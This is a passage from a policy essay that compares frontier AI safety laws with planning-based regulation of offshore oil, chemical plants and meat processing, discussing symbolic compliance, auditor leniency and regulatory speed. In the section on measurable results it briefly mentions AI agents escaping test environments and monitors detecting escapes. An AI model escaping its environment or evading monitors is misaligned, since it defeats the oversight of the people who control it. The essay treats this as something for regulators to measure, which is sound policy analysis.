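The government responded by requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management system, a broader kind of plan, and to submit it to independent auditors. It also gave all employees the power to stop work in a dangerous situation. Britain had already begun requiring safety cases for oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Its regulator must approve each one. Norway's regulator doesn't approve plans, but it and labor unions help companies write them. When *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* compared the three systems, it was too early to measure which worked best.

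### How paperwork becomes proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, offered an explanation of why authorities accept weak paperwork. She studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created visible structures, such as written policies, special offices and complaint procedures. Edelman used the term "symbolic compliance" to describe how personnel managers and lawyers came to treat these structures as compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

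*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges, too, became more likely over time to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had treated people fairly. They deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. Through this process, the companies that the law was meant to control ended up defining what it meant.

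Preparedness is hard to observe, so a court or an official may look only for a safety committee, a named threshold and a signed risk assessment. Frontier AI laws leave plenty of room for this, since the American ones borrowed heavily from the companies' own frameworks and mostly require developers to describe their approach to safety.

One of Edelman's conditions is missing, however, because the attorney general enforces SB 53, and a state has far more power than a dismissed employee. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, California used OpenAI's published assurances as evidence against the company instead of accepting them as proof of good conduct. The change Edelman described took decades, so one lawsuit in the first year is weak evidence about what officials and courts will accept later.

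A complaints office can help people and a risk committee can stop a release, but an insincere company can build the same committee as a sincere one. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of pulp and paper mills by Robert Kagan, who sorted managers into types ranging from "true believers" to "environmental laggards". Mills with committed managers had better environmental performance. If commitment produces the results, and good plans are mostly written by managers who already have it, then forcing an indifferent company to write a plan will achieve little. Kagan's result doesn't settle this, because commitment and formal systems may each help, and researchers have trouble measuring attitudes separately from actions.

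### What frontier AI has in common with the successes

The clearest successes had countable results, such as pounds of chemicals, bacteria in a sample or violations of a water standard. AI developers could also measure some useful things, including the share of attacks that a filter stops, the minutes before a monitor detects an escape, and the number of times agents leave a test environment. A law could require developers to report these figures to the regulator, and could perhaps eventually set limits for some of them.

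The figures might be a poor measure of the risk of the worst outcomes. The National Academies warn that an oil company can reduce everyday injuries on its platforms with little visible effect on the risks that lead to explosions. Similarly, a developer could stop its agents from accessing the internet when they shouldn't and still be unprepared for a customer who wants to build a biological weapon. The National Academies also doubt that anyone can prove statistically that a regulation has reduced catastrophes, because catastrophes are so rare.

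Inspectors need enough expertise to judge a plan as well as check that a company follows it. AI regulators are short of such people, but they have only a handful of leading developers to inspect. By comparison, the 1992 chemical rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, and the Department of Agriculture inspected roughly 5,000 meat and poultry plants. A government could afford to keep several specialists at each leading AI developer all year, as it does with inspectors at meat plants, though attracting good ones would be harder than paying them. None of the AI laws provides for this.

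Frontier AI doesn't yet have reliable independent checks, and even the Illinois audits will rely on auditors hired by the companies. Coglianese and Lazer warned in 2003, soon after a series of accounting scandals, that such auditors are likely to be a little more lenient than government inspectors. Massachusetts decided who could certify a factory's plan, and Illinois could license AI auditors similarly. A license alone would not have fixed the Nimrod review, because QinetiQ was qualified and still did the work badly, so someone also has to check the auditors from time to time.

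Food plants and factories had many chances to learn from mistakes. A meat plant that fails a Salmonella test can change its procedure and test again the next week. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the laws describe, so developers must learn mostly from smaller accidents. For this reason, the National Academies recommend that regulators work with industry to collect and study near misses. Many occurred in 2026, but neither the state laws nor the European Code requires companies to report most of them. Legislators could probably fix this more easily than any of the other missing conditions.

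### Where the comparison breaks down

The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle. Coglianese and Lazer worried that a slow regulator would either lock meat plants into old plans or fall years behind whenever the plants changed them. The bacteria stayed much the same during such delays, but AI models keep gaining abilities, and developers can rewrite the frameworks that cover them several times in a few months. A regulator that took five years to review a framework would be examining safeguards for models no longer in use.

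The speed of change in frontier AI also makes the effects of safety laws harder to study. Bennear studied 31,000 plants, many in states without a planning law, and could follow them for years while they made similar products. There are few frontier AI developers and no control group, and the developers' products change within months. Even if the laws work well, a study as convincing as Bennear's is unlikely.

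Other industries usually got their rules after a disaster. The chemical rules followed Bhopal, the British offshore system followed Piper Alpha, and Norway sped up its reform after a platform sank in 1980, killing 123 people. In each case, regulators could write rules to address failures that investigators had examined. The AI laws came before any such disaster, so lawmakers had to guess which failures would matter, and the first well-known accident fell outside the laws' definition of an incident.

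Some AI disasters might be similar in size to disasters that societies have learned from before. The death toll on Piper Alpha was more than three times California's threshold for a catastrophe. But some of the law's supporters also worry about disasters that could kill millions, and a safety plan for those has to work without lessons from an earlier failure.
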